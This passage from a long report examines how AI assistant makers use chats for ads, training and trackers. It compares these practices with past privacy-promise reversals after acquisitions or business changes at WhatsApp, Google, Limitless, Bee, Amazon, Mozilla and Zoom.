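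If personalization is on, ChatGPT's ad system can also use a user's past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI says this use began in February 2026 but does not say how far back the chats and memories can go. So a remark someone made in 2024, when ChatGPT had no ads, could apparently help choose an ad today. OpenAI would then be reusing data it collected under different expectations.

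If Irene turns off "Personalize ads", the system can use only her current conversation to choose ads. If she turns off only "Past chats and memory", her reactions to earlier ads can apparently still affect which ones she sees. OpenAI doesn't state the default settings for new users, but both switches are probably on, since it tells users they can turn personalization off and its screenshot shows both on.

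Memories may also reach the ad system indirectly, because ChatGPT uses them to shape its answers, which become part of the current conversation. If ChatGPT tells Irene that it recommends cheap shelves because she is paying off a debt, the conversation now mentions the debt. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the signals it uses when personalization is on. This implies that it ignores them when personalization is off, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the system separates the personalized part of an answer from the rest.

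The rules also depend on where the user lives. OpenAI does not yet offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. That may explain why Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, described ads that ignore past chats and memories only weeks after Teixeira reported that the ads use the user's history.

OpenAI has not yet introduced personalized ads in Europe, but its European policy already covers them and explicitly includes past chats, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *ChatGPT-Werbung*. These ads require the user's consent. For generic ads, which draw on the current chat, location, time of day and device type, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent.

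### Who sees no ads, and what advertisers receive

OpenAI doesn't allow ads near conversations about health, mental health and politics. That rule controls where an ad appears, and would not by itself stop the system from using Irene's pregnancy to choose an ad beside a chat about shelves. She has to rely instead on OpenAI's separate statement that it doesn't use sensitive data to infer characteristics about users.

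OpenAI's ad policy also excludes "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys", terms Snyder thinks need clearer definitions. A conversation about $14,000 of credit card debt might count as a sensitive journey or ordinary budgeting. OpenAI staff also review financial advertisers case by case, so a lender that wants to reach Irene must get the company's approval.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. To identify them, it considers the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and the general topics they discuss. Identifying minors this way also requires OpenAI to draw conclusions from adults' behavior.

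Irene could avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by staying on the Free plan and accepting fewer messages and no access to tools such as image generation. If she then reached her message limit, ChatGPT might offer to restore her access if she agreed to see ads. Go users already pay, but they can't avoid ads by accepting these limits unless they switch to the Free plan. Temporary chats never show ads.

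Besides totals, advertisers currently receive any messages a user chooses to send them through an ad. OpenAI says this reporting arrangement applies to "this early test" and that the company "may explore additional measurement insights over time". OpenAI could therefore tell advertisers more about how their ads perform without breaking its promise not to show them chats.

### Ads at Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon

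In a more sweeping change, Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize the posts and ads they see on its other services. Meta gave the example of a conversation about hiking leading to ads for hiking boots. The company excluded health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects, but not personal finances. At launch, it offered no setting to keep conversations with the assistant out of ad selection.

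Meta can use chats with its assistant to target ads in its other apps. Irene could ask Meta AI about debt in April and see a loan ad on Instagram in May.

*Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* (Kenney, 2026) cites an Adweek report on plans to bring ads to Gemini. If Google did so, it would have to either choose the ads without using the conversation or change its promise not to use Gemini chats for ads. Ads chosen without using the conversation would probably earn much less than ads matched to it.

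Microsoft put ads in Copilot well before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT. In October 2024, Microsoft described a feature called "ad voice", which would draw on the whole session rather than just the latest question, according to Privacy International. Such a feature would use more of what a person has said than search advertising does, but less than an ad system that uses memory. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that advertising could eventually have a role in conversations with the company's assistant, Alexa+.

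### Training on chats

Anthropic has been stricter than its competitors about ads but has relaxed its position on training. In February 2026, it pledged to keep Claude free of ads. In August 2025, it had announced that it would start training models on consumers' chats unless they declined. Before then, it generally hadn't trained on those chats.

Anthropic asked existing users to choose in a window where the switch was already on. If they left it on, the company could keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Business customers kept their existing terms.

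This limit on old chats left most of what people had already told Claude under the earlier rule. OpenAI's ad settings have no equivalent limit for old chats and memories. But Anthropic's longer retention period creates a risk unrelated to training. If Irene allows training on a chat in 2026, Anthropic may still have it in 2031, when the company could have different owners or need money more urgently.

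ChatGPT users can opt out of having their chats used for training through the "Improve the model for everyone" setting or a form in OpenAI's privacy portal, and OpenAI says either one is enough. However, The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes forum complaints that the setting had turned back on after app updates or changes of plan. Several users in the EU said theirs had stayed off. These are anecdotes on a blog that collects criticism of AI, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs, but users can easily check the setting after an update.

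Google can also train its models on what people type into Gemini and on its answers, Kenney writes.

### What trackers receive

IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* compares five providers that all promise not to sell data. They still share chat-related data with outside suppliers of cloud computing, analytics, safety tools, human review and customer support.

Some of this sharing happens through trackers, pieces of code that a website loads from another company to measure visits or advertising. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a September 2026 manuscript by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examined trackers in nine assistants. Most of the researchers work at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid.

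*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests run in Spain in May 2026. The testers used Chrome and an Android phone that recorded the traffic from each app. They posed as a user asking about a medical condition, varied the cookie choice, and compared guest, free and paid accounts. They also tested what happened when the user shared a conversation.

Every assistant contacted at least one advertising or tracking service. The researchers counted 44 outside organizations in total. Six of the nine web versions and three of the eight Android apps also sent out information from the conversations. The table gives the results for the web versions, as summarized by Wannenmacher (2026) in *KI-Chatbots*.

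| Assistant | What the web version sent | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat link and identifiers | Datadog |
| Claude | Chat links and identifiers | Datadog, Intercom |
| Perplexity | Chat links and identifiers | Datadog |
| Gemini | Chat title | Google Analytics |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Chat link and title | Intercom |
| Grok (xAI) | Chat link and title; for shared chats, also prompts and screenshots | Several services, including Meta and TikTok |

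The researchers saw no such transfers from DeepSeek, Copilot or Meta AI. Datadog helps companies monitor their software, and Intercom runs customer support chats, so neither is an advertiser in the usual sense.

A link to a chat matters most if the recipient can open it. Only the account holder can open a ChatGPT or Claude link unless they have shared the chat. Grok's links were open to anyone by default, as were those of people who used Perplexity without an account. The blogger ndurner argues in *LeakyLM* that the researchers' first report, from May, was too dramatic, because only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have exposed a conversation's content through its link.

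That criticism is fair, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of trackers reading conversations. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that test links they placed inside Grok conversations received 70 visits from 14 countries over hours or days. Something had evidently processed the contents of those chats, but it's impossible to tell from the visits alone whether it was a tracker, xAI's own software or someone else.

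A chat's title can reveal its subject even when nobody can open the link to the chat. If the assistant titles Irene's chat "Foods to avoid at 11 weeks pregnant", the title reveals that she is pregnant. Trackers that received conversation data often also received identifiers, such as a hashed email address, which is a code computed from the address. An advertising platform that already knows Irene's email address can compute the same code and match the data to her.

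The sharing may often be accidental. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited 42 chatbot websites and traced how tracking scripts obtained conversation titles from some of them. On an ordinary website, a script reads the page title to learn which article or product someone is viewing. A chatbot gives each conversation its own page and writes a title based on the user's prompt, so the same script picks up a summary of the conversation.

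Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern United States, so their results are closer to Irene's situation. They accepted cookies whenever a site asked. Some of their prompts asked for a dentist or, on health sites, described anxiety symptoms. Of the 42 sites, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the exact text of prompts. Among the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked some conversation data, and 11 of those also sent trackers the user's email address.

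A company that promises to keep ads out of its assistant may still share user data with advertising companies, as Anthropic appears to do with Claude. LeakyLM, the IMDEA researchers' May report, describes settings for forwarding Claude users' information to eleven marketing and advertising services, including those of Facebook, TikTok and Google. The information included the user's email address, subscription plan and the address of the page they were on, but the settings blocked conversation titles. The researchers inferred the forwarding from Anthropic's configuration because they couldn't observe traffic between companies' servers. They saw no sign of it when they rejected non-essential cookies.

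Refusing cookies stops less tracking on other assistants. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after the researchers refused cookies, and Cornelißen reports that trackers on four of the nine assistants kept collecting data. The researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts. A paid ChatGPT plan would spare Irene the ads, but it may not remove the trackers.

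The researchers analyzed each combination of settings only once, after pilot tests had given consistent results. They also counted Google Analytics as an outside service when Gemini used it, although Google owns both. A company with its own advertising business doesn't need an outside tracker to connect chats with ads. Gemini sent titles to Google Analytics, but this doesn't show that Google used them to choose ads, so it isn't evidence that the company broke its promise.

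The May and September findings on ChatGPT also differ. The May report described chat titles going from free accounts to Google Analytics, regardless of the user's cookie choices. The September results list only links and identifiers going to Datadog. OpenAI may have changed the system, or the tests may have differed.

According to Cornelißen, the companies responded differently. The researchers wrote to xAI in April and had received no answer by September, when Grok's links were still public. Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta on 3 April, three days after a user filed a class action in the United States and before the researchers published anything. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it. Spain's data protection authority asked for a discussion among EU regulators.

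### When the assistant acts for the user

Newer assistants can also carry out tasks in users' other accounts. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro users have been able to set it to respond whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. It can also work on some websites where the user has signed in, and may stay signed in for later tasks. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through connected accounts, and that they compete with Meta's Muse.

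This changes what a privacy promise has to cover. If Irene asks an agent to watch her inbox for replies from employers, the agent may have to check every new message. Other people wrote those messages and never agreed to the assistant's terms.

OpenAI promises that the model never sees passwords entered for these website tasks and that the company doesn't use them for training. That protects access to Irene's account, but it doesn't cover the pages the agent reads after she signs in, which show her bank balance and order history. She would have to check what the agent's memory and training settings allow.

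OpenAI offers inbox triggers and Dots on paid plans without ads. Free and Go users, who see ads, can't create inbox triggers. This keeps some of the most revealing information away from the ad system, but only because of how OpenAI currently divides its plans. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it has a stronger reason to choose ads based on what an agent learns.

Agents also send users' information to other companies. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive a user's name or email address from its ad system. But if Irene has an agent order a crib, the shop needs her name and address to deliver it, and can keep them under its own privacy policy.

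## What happened to users' data when a company was bought?

Another company could gain control of Irene's data by buying the maker of her assistant. The data might never leave the maker's servers, but the new owner would control the privacy policy, as Facebook has controlled WhatsApp's since buying the company in 2014.

### What WhatsApp promised

The founders of WhatsApp, a messaging app launched in 2009, did not want to be involved in advertising. In November 2009, co-founder Jan Koum wrote that the company would "not ever sell your personal information to anyone". In 2012 he told users, "Your data isn't even in the picture." Under its July 2012 privacy policy, WhatsApp would not use phone numbers for marketing without consent or keep messages after delivering them.

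Facebook (now Meta) announced in February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. "Here's what will change for you, our users: nothing," wrote WhatsApp's chief executive, Jan Koum, adding that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said WhatsApp's use of data would not change. *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2016), filed jointly by the privacy group EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy, includes these statements.

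The two groups had doubted the promises from the start and complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2014. On 10 April, Jessica Rich, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's promises would still apply after the purchase. The companies would need users to actively agree before they used data WhatsApp had already collected in a way materially inconsistent with those promises. For data collected in future, she only recommended letting users opt out, according to the FTC's summary of the letter.

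Facebook was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case, and Rich could point to a serious penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation. *Acquisitions Don't Nullify Prior Privacy Promises* (2014), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treated the letter as a caution to every company planning a purchase. But according to a footnote, the letter gave Rich's own views and not necessarily those of the Commission, so her warning did not commit the Commission to enforcement.

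### What Facebook received in 2016

On 25 August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would give Facebook each user's phone number and the time they last used the app. If Irene had joined WhatsApp in 2013 and separately given Facebook the same number, Facebook could now tell that both accounts were hers. WhatsApp said the data would help Facebook suggest friends and show "more relevant ads". It also gave less commercial reasons, such as fighting spam, and presented the new terms as part of a plan to let people message businesses.

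Existing users had 30 days to refuse the use of their data for ads. The first screen that asked them to accept the new terms did not mention sharing with Facebook. To refuse, they had to untick a box on a second screen or find it in their settings. Facebook still received their data for its other purposes. People who joined later did not get this choice.

EPIC argued that an opt-out was not the affirmative consent Rich had asked for. That seems right for phone numbers WhatsApp already held, since a user who did nothing had not agreed to anything. In its March 2015 guidance, the FTC had told merging companies to get "express affirmative consent" before changing earlier promises. The agency looked into the complaint but does not appear to have brought a case over the change.

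Authorities in other countries did more to protect data WhatsApp had already collected. *The WhatsApp Privacy Saga (Part 1)* (sflc_admin, 2016) recounts how two students challenged the new policy in the Delhi High Court. The court upheld the policy with some restrictions, including a ban on sharing data collected before 25 September 2016, according to Legally India's *WhatsApp-Facebook Data Sharing*. The UK's privacy regulator opened an investigation within days of the policy change. It ended in March 2018, when WhatsApp signed an undertaking not to share personal data with Facebook until it could do so in line with the GDPR.

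### From an opt-out to a condition

In January 2021, WhatsApp told users they would have to accept new terms to keep using the app. Many people downloaded rivals such as Signal and Telegram, and WhatsApp postponed the deadline from February to May. It later dropped its plan to limit the accounts of people who refused.

Meta says the 2021 update mainly concerned messages to businesses, left personal messages as private as before and did not expand sharing with Facebook. The last point is an awkward defense, because the sharing had begun in 2016. India's competition regulator disagreed with Meta, finding that the terms expanded data collection and sharing on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis, according to JURIST's *Meta to appeal India penalty on WhatsApp privacy policy* (2024).

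Three of the main fines connected with the purchase were for different things.

| Date | Authority | Reason | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | European Commission | Facebook gave misleading information during the review of the purchase | €110 million |
| September 2021 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | WhatsApp did not explain clearly how it used data and shared it with Facebook | €225 million |
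| November 2024 | Competition Commission of India | The 2021 terms imposed unfair conditions on users | ₹213.14 crore (about $25.4 million) |

In 2014, Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found in 2017 that this had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known. Facebook said its errors were unintentional. The Commission fined Facebook but left the purchase in place. It had approved the purchase without conditions on data, though it later set such conditions when it approved Google's purchase of Fitbit.

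Ireland fined WhatsApp for explaining its practices badly, and WhatsApp appealed. India came closest to punishing the change itself. Its regulator ordered an investigation in March 2021, and court challenges to the investigation lasted until October 2022, according to a timeline from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. The regulator's decision came two years after that.

The order also banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing data with other Meta companies for advertising. In November 2025 an appeals tribunal upheld the fine but struck down the ban, according to The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC*. WhatsApp then told India's Supreme Court that it would carry out the remaining directions by 16 March 2026. Thyagarajan's *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order* explains that these directions require WhatsApp to give users more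 control over whether other Meta companies receive their data. Indian users were due to get a proper choice five years after WhatsApp announced the terms. The Free Press Journal's *Indian Supreme Court To Hear Meta, WhatsApp Pleas Against ₹213 Crore Penalty* (2026) reported that Meta's appeal against the penalty and a cross-appeal by the regulator were still before the court in February.

At the exchange rates of the time, the three fines total a little over $400 million, which is about 2% of the announced purchase price, or roughly 40 cents for each of the billion people who used WhatsApp in 2016. In the earlier model of when relaxing a promise pays, a one-time penalty of 40 cents per user raises the threshold by about 4 cents a year. Other countries fined Meta too, so the real total is higher, but twice the amount would still raise the threshold by less than 10 cents a year. Fines on this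 scale would deter a company only if the new use of data were worth almost nothing to it.

### What Meta still can't read

WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016, four months before it announced that it would share data with Facebook. The text of personal messages has stayed encrypted through every later change of terms, with the keys held only on users' devices. Facebook received account data and metadata about how people use the service, such as when they were last active.

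Both of WhatsApp's founders had left by 2018, but the encryption remained. A new privacy policy could let Facebook use the phone numbers on WhatsApp's servers, but it could not make encrypted messages readable. To read them, Facebook would have to change the app, which security researchers examine. WhatsApp also had no large archive of messages to exploit. It told the Delhi court that it kept only undelivered messages, for up to 30 days.

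Meta introduced ads to WhatsApp in June 2025, eleven years after Koum's promise. It put them in the Updates tab, away from personal chats, and said it would choose them using information such as the user's city, language and the channels they follow, but not their messages. People who had linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts could also see ads based on their activity there. Few users in 2014 would have thought Koum's promise allowed ads in another tab, though Meta can argue that it did, because he literally promised only that no ads would interrupt their communication.

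Assistants store much more that a buyer could use. Irene's conversations about her debt are equivalent to WhatsApp messages, but the company that runs her assistant can read them and has kept them. WhatsApp itself encrypts messages between friends end to end, but it sends questions for Meta AI to Meta so that the assistant can answer them.

### Google and DoubleClick

Google kept a promise about a purchase for longer. In 2007 it agreed to buy DoubleClick, an advertising company that used cookies, small files that let it recognize the same browser on many websites. DoubleClick could tell that a browser had visited a debt advice page, but not whose browser it was. Google knew the names of people with Gmail accounts. If it combined these records, it could connect named people with much of what they read online.

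The Center for Digital Democracy campaigned against the deal on privacy grounds, but the FTC approved it that December. Google's privacy policy promised that it would not combine DoubleClick's cookie data with personally identifiable information unless the user opted in.

Google deleted that promise in June 2016, more than eight years after it completed the purchase. The new text allowed it to connect a person's activity on other sites with their Google account, depending on their settings. The news organization ProPublica reported that October that Google had switched this on by default for new accounts and asked existing users to opt in. Google said that its old system dated from before smartphones, when people did not move between several devices, and that users could still refuse.

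Google asked existing users first, as its old promise required, and treated them better than WhatsApp did its users two months later. But someone who opened an account in 2017 started with the linking switched on. A promise like this protects a smaller share of users every year, as new users join under the new default.

DoubleClick's records also became more revealing when Google could combine them with its own. The same could happen to an assistant's memories. If a retailer bought the assistant's company, a note that Irene is in debt would be useful to it, and more useful alongside ten years of her purchases.

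### Limitless

Meta's purchase of Limitless is a closer comparison, because Limitless kept people's conversations so that an AI could use them. Limitless made the Pendant, a small wearable microphone, and software that transcribed and summarized what it picked up.

Before the sale, Limitless stated on a help page, "We will never sell your data or do advertising." The company said its interests matched its customers' because they paid for the service through an optional subscription. In *Privacy with Limitless*, Liou also pledged not to access anyone's data without permission. Customers could also protect particular meetings with end-to-end encryption, using their own password.

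Limitless announced on 5 December 2025 that Meta had bought it. Its chief executive, Siroker, wrote in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, "Your data will remain safe." He also told existing customers that they would no longer have to pay, which removed the reason the company had given for its promise. The Pendant now belonged to Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising.

Customers could continue only if they agreed to a new privacy policy and new terms. Those who didn't want to could export their recordings and delete them. The service closed the same day in the European Union, the UK, Brazil, China, Israel, South Korea and Turkey, and customers there had two weeks to download their information before the company deleted it. Siroker gave no reason for the choice of countries. In the United States, the recordings of customers who ignored the announcement would have stayed on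 the company's servers.

Limitless' *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day the acquisition was announced, allows the company to disclose information to others in its corporate group, which now includes Meta, to develop products "across our corporate group". Limitless' old promise not to sell data would not prevent this, because it can give recordings to its parent company without selling them.

The same policy has an unusually protective transfer clause. After a purchase, the policy in force when the company collected the information still governs its use. On a plain reading, the June 2025 wording should still cover a conversation the Pendant recorded that month. But Meta could argue that customers who accepted the new policy agreed to new uses of their old recordings too. The policy doesn't settle this. If Limitless materially changes how it uses information it already has, it promises only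 to notify people.

It isn't publicly known whether Meta has used the recordings in its own products. Limitless' later *Privacy* page still lets customers export and delete their data, or have their audio deleted automatically after a day, a week, a month or a year, but it doesn't include the earlier promise about selling data and advertising. Limitless guaranteed support only through 2026 and didn't explain in its announcement what will happen to stored recordings after that. Anyone who still has conversations there would be wise to export and delete them before the end of 2026.

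### Bee

Bee sold a $50 wristband that transcribed its wearer's conversations and could draw on their emails, contacts and location. Its policy was not to store audio. When Amazon agreed to buy the company in July 2025, a reporter asked whether that policy would continue. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company "cares deeply" about privacy and had never been in the business of selling customers' personal information, according to Roth, in *Amazon buys Bee AI wearable that listens to everything you say*. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that this reply did not commit Amazon to keeping the policy.

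So far, Bee's users have done better than that answer suggested. In a post on Amazon's website in early 2026, Bee's co-founder wrote that Bee still stored no audio and described a new layer of privacy that prevents even Amazon and Bee from accessing a customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them. Amazon has since described these as encrypted "with keys only you control". If the system works as described, the purchase strengthened Bee users' privacy, unlike the purchases of WhatsApp and Limitless.

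Bee is also learning more about its users. It can now act on their emails and calendars and point out trends in their moods and "shifts" in their relationships. In October 2026 Amazon launched two new Bee devices, at $75 and $100 (Slashdot, *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations*, 2026). Amazon promises shopping recommendations based on what Bee learns (TechRadar, *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations*).

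Recommendations of this kind don't conflict with Amazon's statement that it doesn't sell personal information, because Amazon is using the information itself. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that Amazon can't read the transcripts. Amazon could recommend products without reading them if the software makes its choices on the customer's own phone, or in a part of a server that Amazon's staff can't access. Even then, if Bee hears Irene talk about her pregnancy and recommends a crib, and she buys it from Amazon, the company could infer from the order that she is pregnant, which the transcript's encryption was meant to keep private.

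Bee also introduced a paid plan with the new devices. People who already owned a Bee keep their existing features for free, and Bee's FAQ tells them, "Nothing changes for you." That assurance covers features and price, whereas Koum was also talking about privacy when he used almost the same words in 2014.

None of these arrangements gives any choice to the other people in the conversation. In *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, Bishop (2026) reports that Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, criticized the new devices because their consent prompt and indicator light reach the wearer, not the people whose voices the device picks up. Amazon replied that Bee shuts off automatically and reminds users to ask permission. Limitless also made the wearer responsible for getting consent. For example, a friend's device might record Irene talking about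 her job search. Irene has no account with the device's maker, so if the company is sold, nobody will ask her to accept new terms, and she will have no button to delete what she said.

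## What happened when the owner stayed the same but the business changed?

Google, Amazon and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, all withdrew or weakened privacy commitments without being sold. If the company that makes Irene's assistant launches a product that works better with what she has already told the assistant, the company has much the same reason to change its terms as a new owner would.

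### Google combines its records

At the start of 2012, Google had more than 70 privacy documents for its products. On 24 January it announced that it would merge more than 60 of them into one policy from 1 March. "We'll treat you as a single user across all our products," Google wrote in *Updating our privacy policies and terms of service* (2012). It could now use a person's searches to help choose the videos they saw on YouTube. Google presented the change mainly as a simplification, and regulators had been asking for shorter policies. It also said it could show more relevant ads.

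A small edit in the new policy mattered more than merging the documents. Google had previously promised to ask for consent before using information "in a manner different than the purpose for which it was collected". According to an archived comparison published by Google, it now promised to ask only about purposes "other than those that are set out in this Privacy Policy". To decide whether to ask for consent to a new use of, say, a 2011 search for debt advice, Google had previously had to compare that use with the original purpose of collecting the search. Now it only had to check its own list of purposes, which it could lengthen by updating the policy.

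Google had recently got into legal trouble over the old sentence. When the company launched Buzz, a social network built into Gmail, thousands of people complained that it exposed their email contacts, including, in some cases, ex-spouses and patients. The FTC quoted the sentence when it charged Google with breaking its promises, and the two settled in October 2011. Three months later, Google announced a replacement promise that would be much harder to break.

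Google disputed that much had changed. In a blog post just before the merger, Google (2012) wrote that its policies had "always allowed" it to combine information from different products, except for YouTube and Search histories. The old policy partly supports this, since it let Google combine account information with information from other services. But search histories were a large exception, because people search for their illnesses, debts and job prospects.

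Users could not opt out of the merger and keep using the services as before. But they could turn off their search and YouTube histories, keep separate accounts, or use some services without signing in.

Some American users sued Google. Judge Paul Grewal wrote in *In re Google, Inc. Privacy Policy Litigation* (2012) that they had raised "serious questions regarding Google's respect for consumers' privacy", but he dismissed the case because they had not identified a concrete harm. Earlier courts had refused to treat unauthorized disclosure alone as an injury, and Google had disclosed the data only "to itself". He let the users amend their complaint, and two claims survived a later ruling, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

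European regulators did find violations. Spain fined Google €900,000 in December 2013 and France fined it €150,000 the following month, according to EDRi's *Google was fined by French and Spanish Data Protection Authorities* (2014). The French fine was the maximum allowed, but tiny for Google. The French regulator found that Google was combining data across its services "without any legal basis", Inforrm (2014) reported. The UK's regulator thought the policy was too vague and got Google to promise better explanations, according to Fortune (2015).

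Google nevertheless kept combining the data. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, secured more choice for users in October 2023, according to its *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google*. Since 6 March 2024, twelve years after the merger, people across the EU have been able to choose which of several services, including Search, YouTube and Maps, may share their data. Google's *About DMA & your linked services* attributes this to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms.

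### Amazon withdraws a setting

WhatsApp's encryption outlasted several changes to its privacy policy, which suggests that technical protections are safer than written ones, although the company that builds them can also remove them.

In 2021 Amazon offered some owners of its Echo smart speakers a way to keep voice recordings off its servers. A chip in the speaker would recognize the command, and the speaker would delete the audio. Dave Limp, Amazon's head of devices, promoted the option with the line "Privacy is an opportunity for invention". SlashGear's *Amazon Skips The Cloud With Local Alexa Processing* explains that the option was initially available only in the United States, on two models, and that owners had to switch it on.

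In March 2025 Amazon emailed the people using this setting, called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", to say it would end on the 28th, giving them about two weeks' notice. Amazon was adding generative AI features to its assistant, Alexa, that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud", according to the email reproduced in Boing Boing's *No more opting out of Alexa getting your voice recordings for AI* (2025).

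These users could not keep the old setting. Amazon moved anyone who did nothing to a different one, "Don't save recordings", as BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* explains. Despite the similar name, the new setting sends audio to Amazon, so the protection now depends on Amazon's policy of not keeping it rather than on the speaker's design. Users also lost Alexa's voice ID, which recognizes who is speaking, according to Jackson's *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (2025).

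Amazon could do this to speakers people had already bought because it controls their software. Amazon's technical reason is plausible, since a large language model needs far more computing power than a chip that recognizes simple commands. It also had a commercial reason. ANU's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* connects the change with an effort to make the devices profitable. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* describes earlier research by Iqbal, one of the university's experts, into how Amazon infers people's interests from what they say to its speakers and uses those interests to target ads.

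Amazon defended the decision by saying that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had turned the setting on, KIRO 7 reported. Few people will defend a protection that they first have to find and switch on, so Amazon risked little revenue by removing this one. If Amazon earned $20 a year from each Echo user (an invented figure) and everyone who used the setting left, the earlier model of when relaxing a promise pays shows that Amazon would need only 0.6 cents more a year from each remaining user to come out ahead.

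But Amazon never received the audio of commands people gave while using the setting from 2021 to 2025, so no later product can use that audio. Google, by contrast, already had years of searches on its servers when it rewrote its policy. A technical protection would still be worth having for Irene even if her assistant's maker later removed it, provided the company never held a readable copy of what she said while the protection was in place.

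### Mozilla takes back "never"

In its Firefox FAQ, Mozilla used to answer the question of whether the browser sells personal data with "Nope. Never have, never will." It added, "That's a promise." Mozilla deleted the passage, which Forrester later quoted, in early 2025, around the time it introduced new terms of use.

Mozilla now says it doesn't sell data "in the way that most people think about 'selling data'", according to *Mozilla wants your trust back* (Gülen, 2025). Mozilla attributed the edit to "legal minutia around terms like 'sells'". That concern is reasonable, since California's privacy law, for example, can treat an exchange of personal information for something other than money as a sale. A company might therefore "sell" data through an advertising partnership without handing over a customer list for cash. The same concern may explain why OpenAI puts "sell" in quotation marks.

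Mozilla may have changed how it describes its use of data without changing what it does with the data. But people who had chosen Firefox because of the word "never" lost that assurance, and their only remedy was to switch browsers.

Mozilla did not restore its old answer about selling data, but it did change another part of the new terms after users objected. The terms had given Mozilla a "nonexclusive, royalty-free, worldwide license" to use information people entered in Firefox to help them use online content. Tech Edition's *Mozilla updates Firefox terms after criticism over data handling* reports that Mozilla soon replaced this wording. *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that by 1 March 2025 Mozilla had limited the license to "doing as you request with the content you input in Firefox" and added that it gained no ownership of that content.

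### When companies back down

Zoom, the video-meeting company, retreated further. In March 2023 it gave itself a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" to customers' content, as quoted by ISACA, a professional association. The permitted uses included "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training", according to the Mozilla Foundation (2023), a critic of the change. Few people noticed until the website Stack Diary reported on it in August. People then began to worry about therapy sessions and legal meetings held over Zoom (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

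On 7 August Zoom said it did not train AI on audio, video or chat without customers' consent. It said it had wanted the broad license so that it could offer services such as meeting recordings without questions about its rights. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, made a similar pledge on LinkedIn the next day, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Zoom's Updated Terms of Service Signal Change in AI Data Usage Practices*.

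Public statements like these would have left the disputed clause in the contract, but by 11 August Zoom (2023) had changed its terms to say that it does not use customers' communications to train its own or anyone else's AI models. That assurance covers content but not what Zoom calls "Service Generated Data", such as telemetry and diagnostic data, which the company could use for AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

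The pressure probably worked partly because Zoom's customers included hospitals and universities, which have legal duties to protect records and can each move thousands of users elsewhere with one decision. Washington State University passed on to its users Zoom's assurance about education records and the company's statement that it routinely signs student data protection agreements. Individual users also benefited from the change in the terms.

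Zoom and Mozilla also had little to lose by backing down. By its own account, Zoom was not training on meetings without consent, so it gave up a right it wasn't using. Mozilla said its new wording only described more clearly the limited way it handled users' data. Google and Amazon wanted the data for products they were already building, and they went ahead despite criticism. WhatsApp likewise kept its 2021 terms despite the protests. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that an outcry would be more likely to help Irene if her assistant's maker had written its terms too broadly than if it was already earning money from her memories.

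### How typical are these cases?

A list of famous reversals can't show how often companies keep their promises. Researchers have collected privacy policies on a much larger scale, which helps answer part of that question.

*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2020) describes the Princeton-Leuven corpus of about a million policies from more than 130,000 websites, spanning more than two decades. Policies doubled in length over that time, and the schooling needed to read a typical one rose from about 12 years in 2000 to 13 in 2019. In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) examined more than 50,000 policies from 1996 to 2021 and also found them getting harder to read, particularly around the introduction of new privacy laws. Companies may have been disclosing more because the law required it, so a longer policy isn't necessarily weaker.

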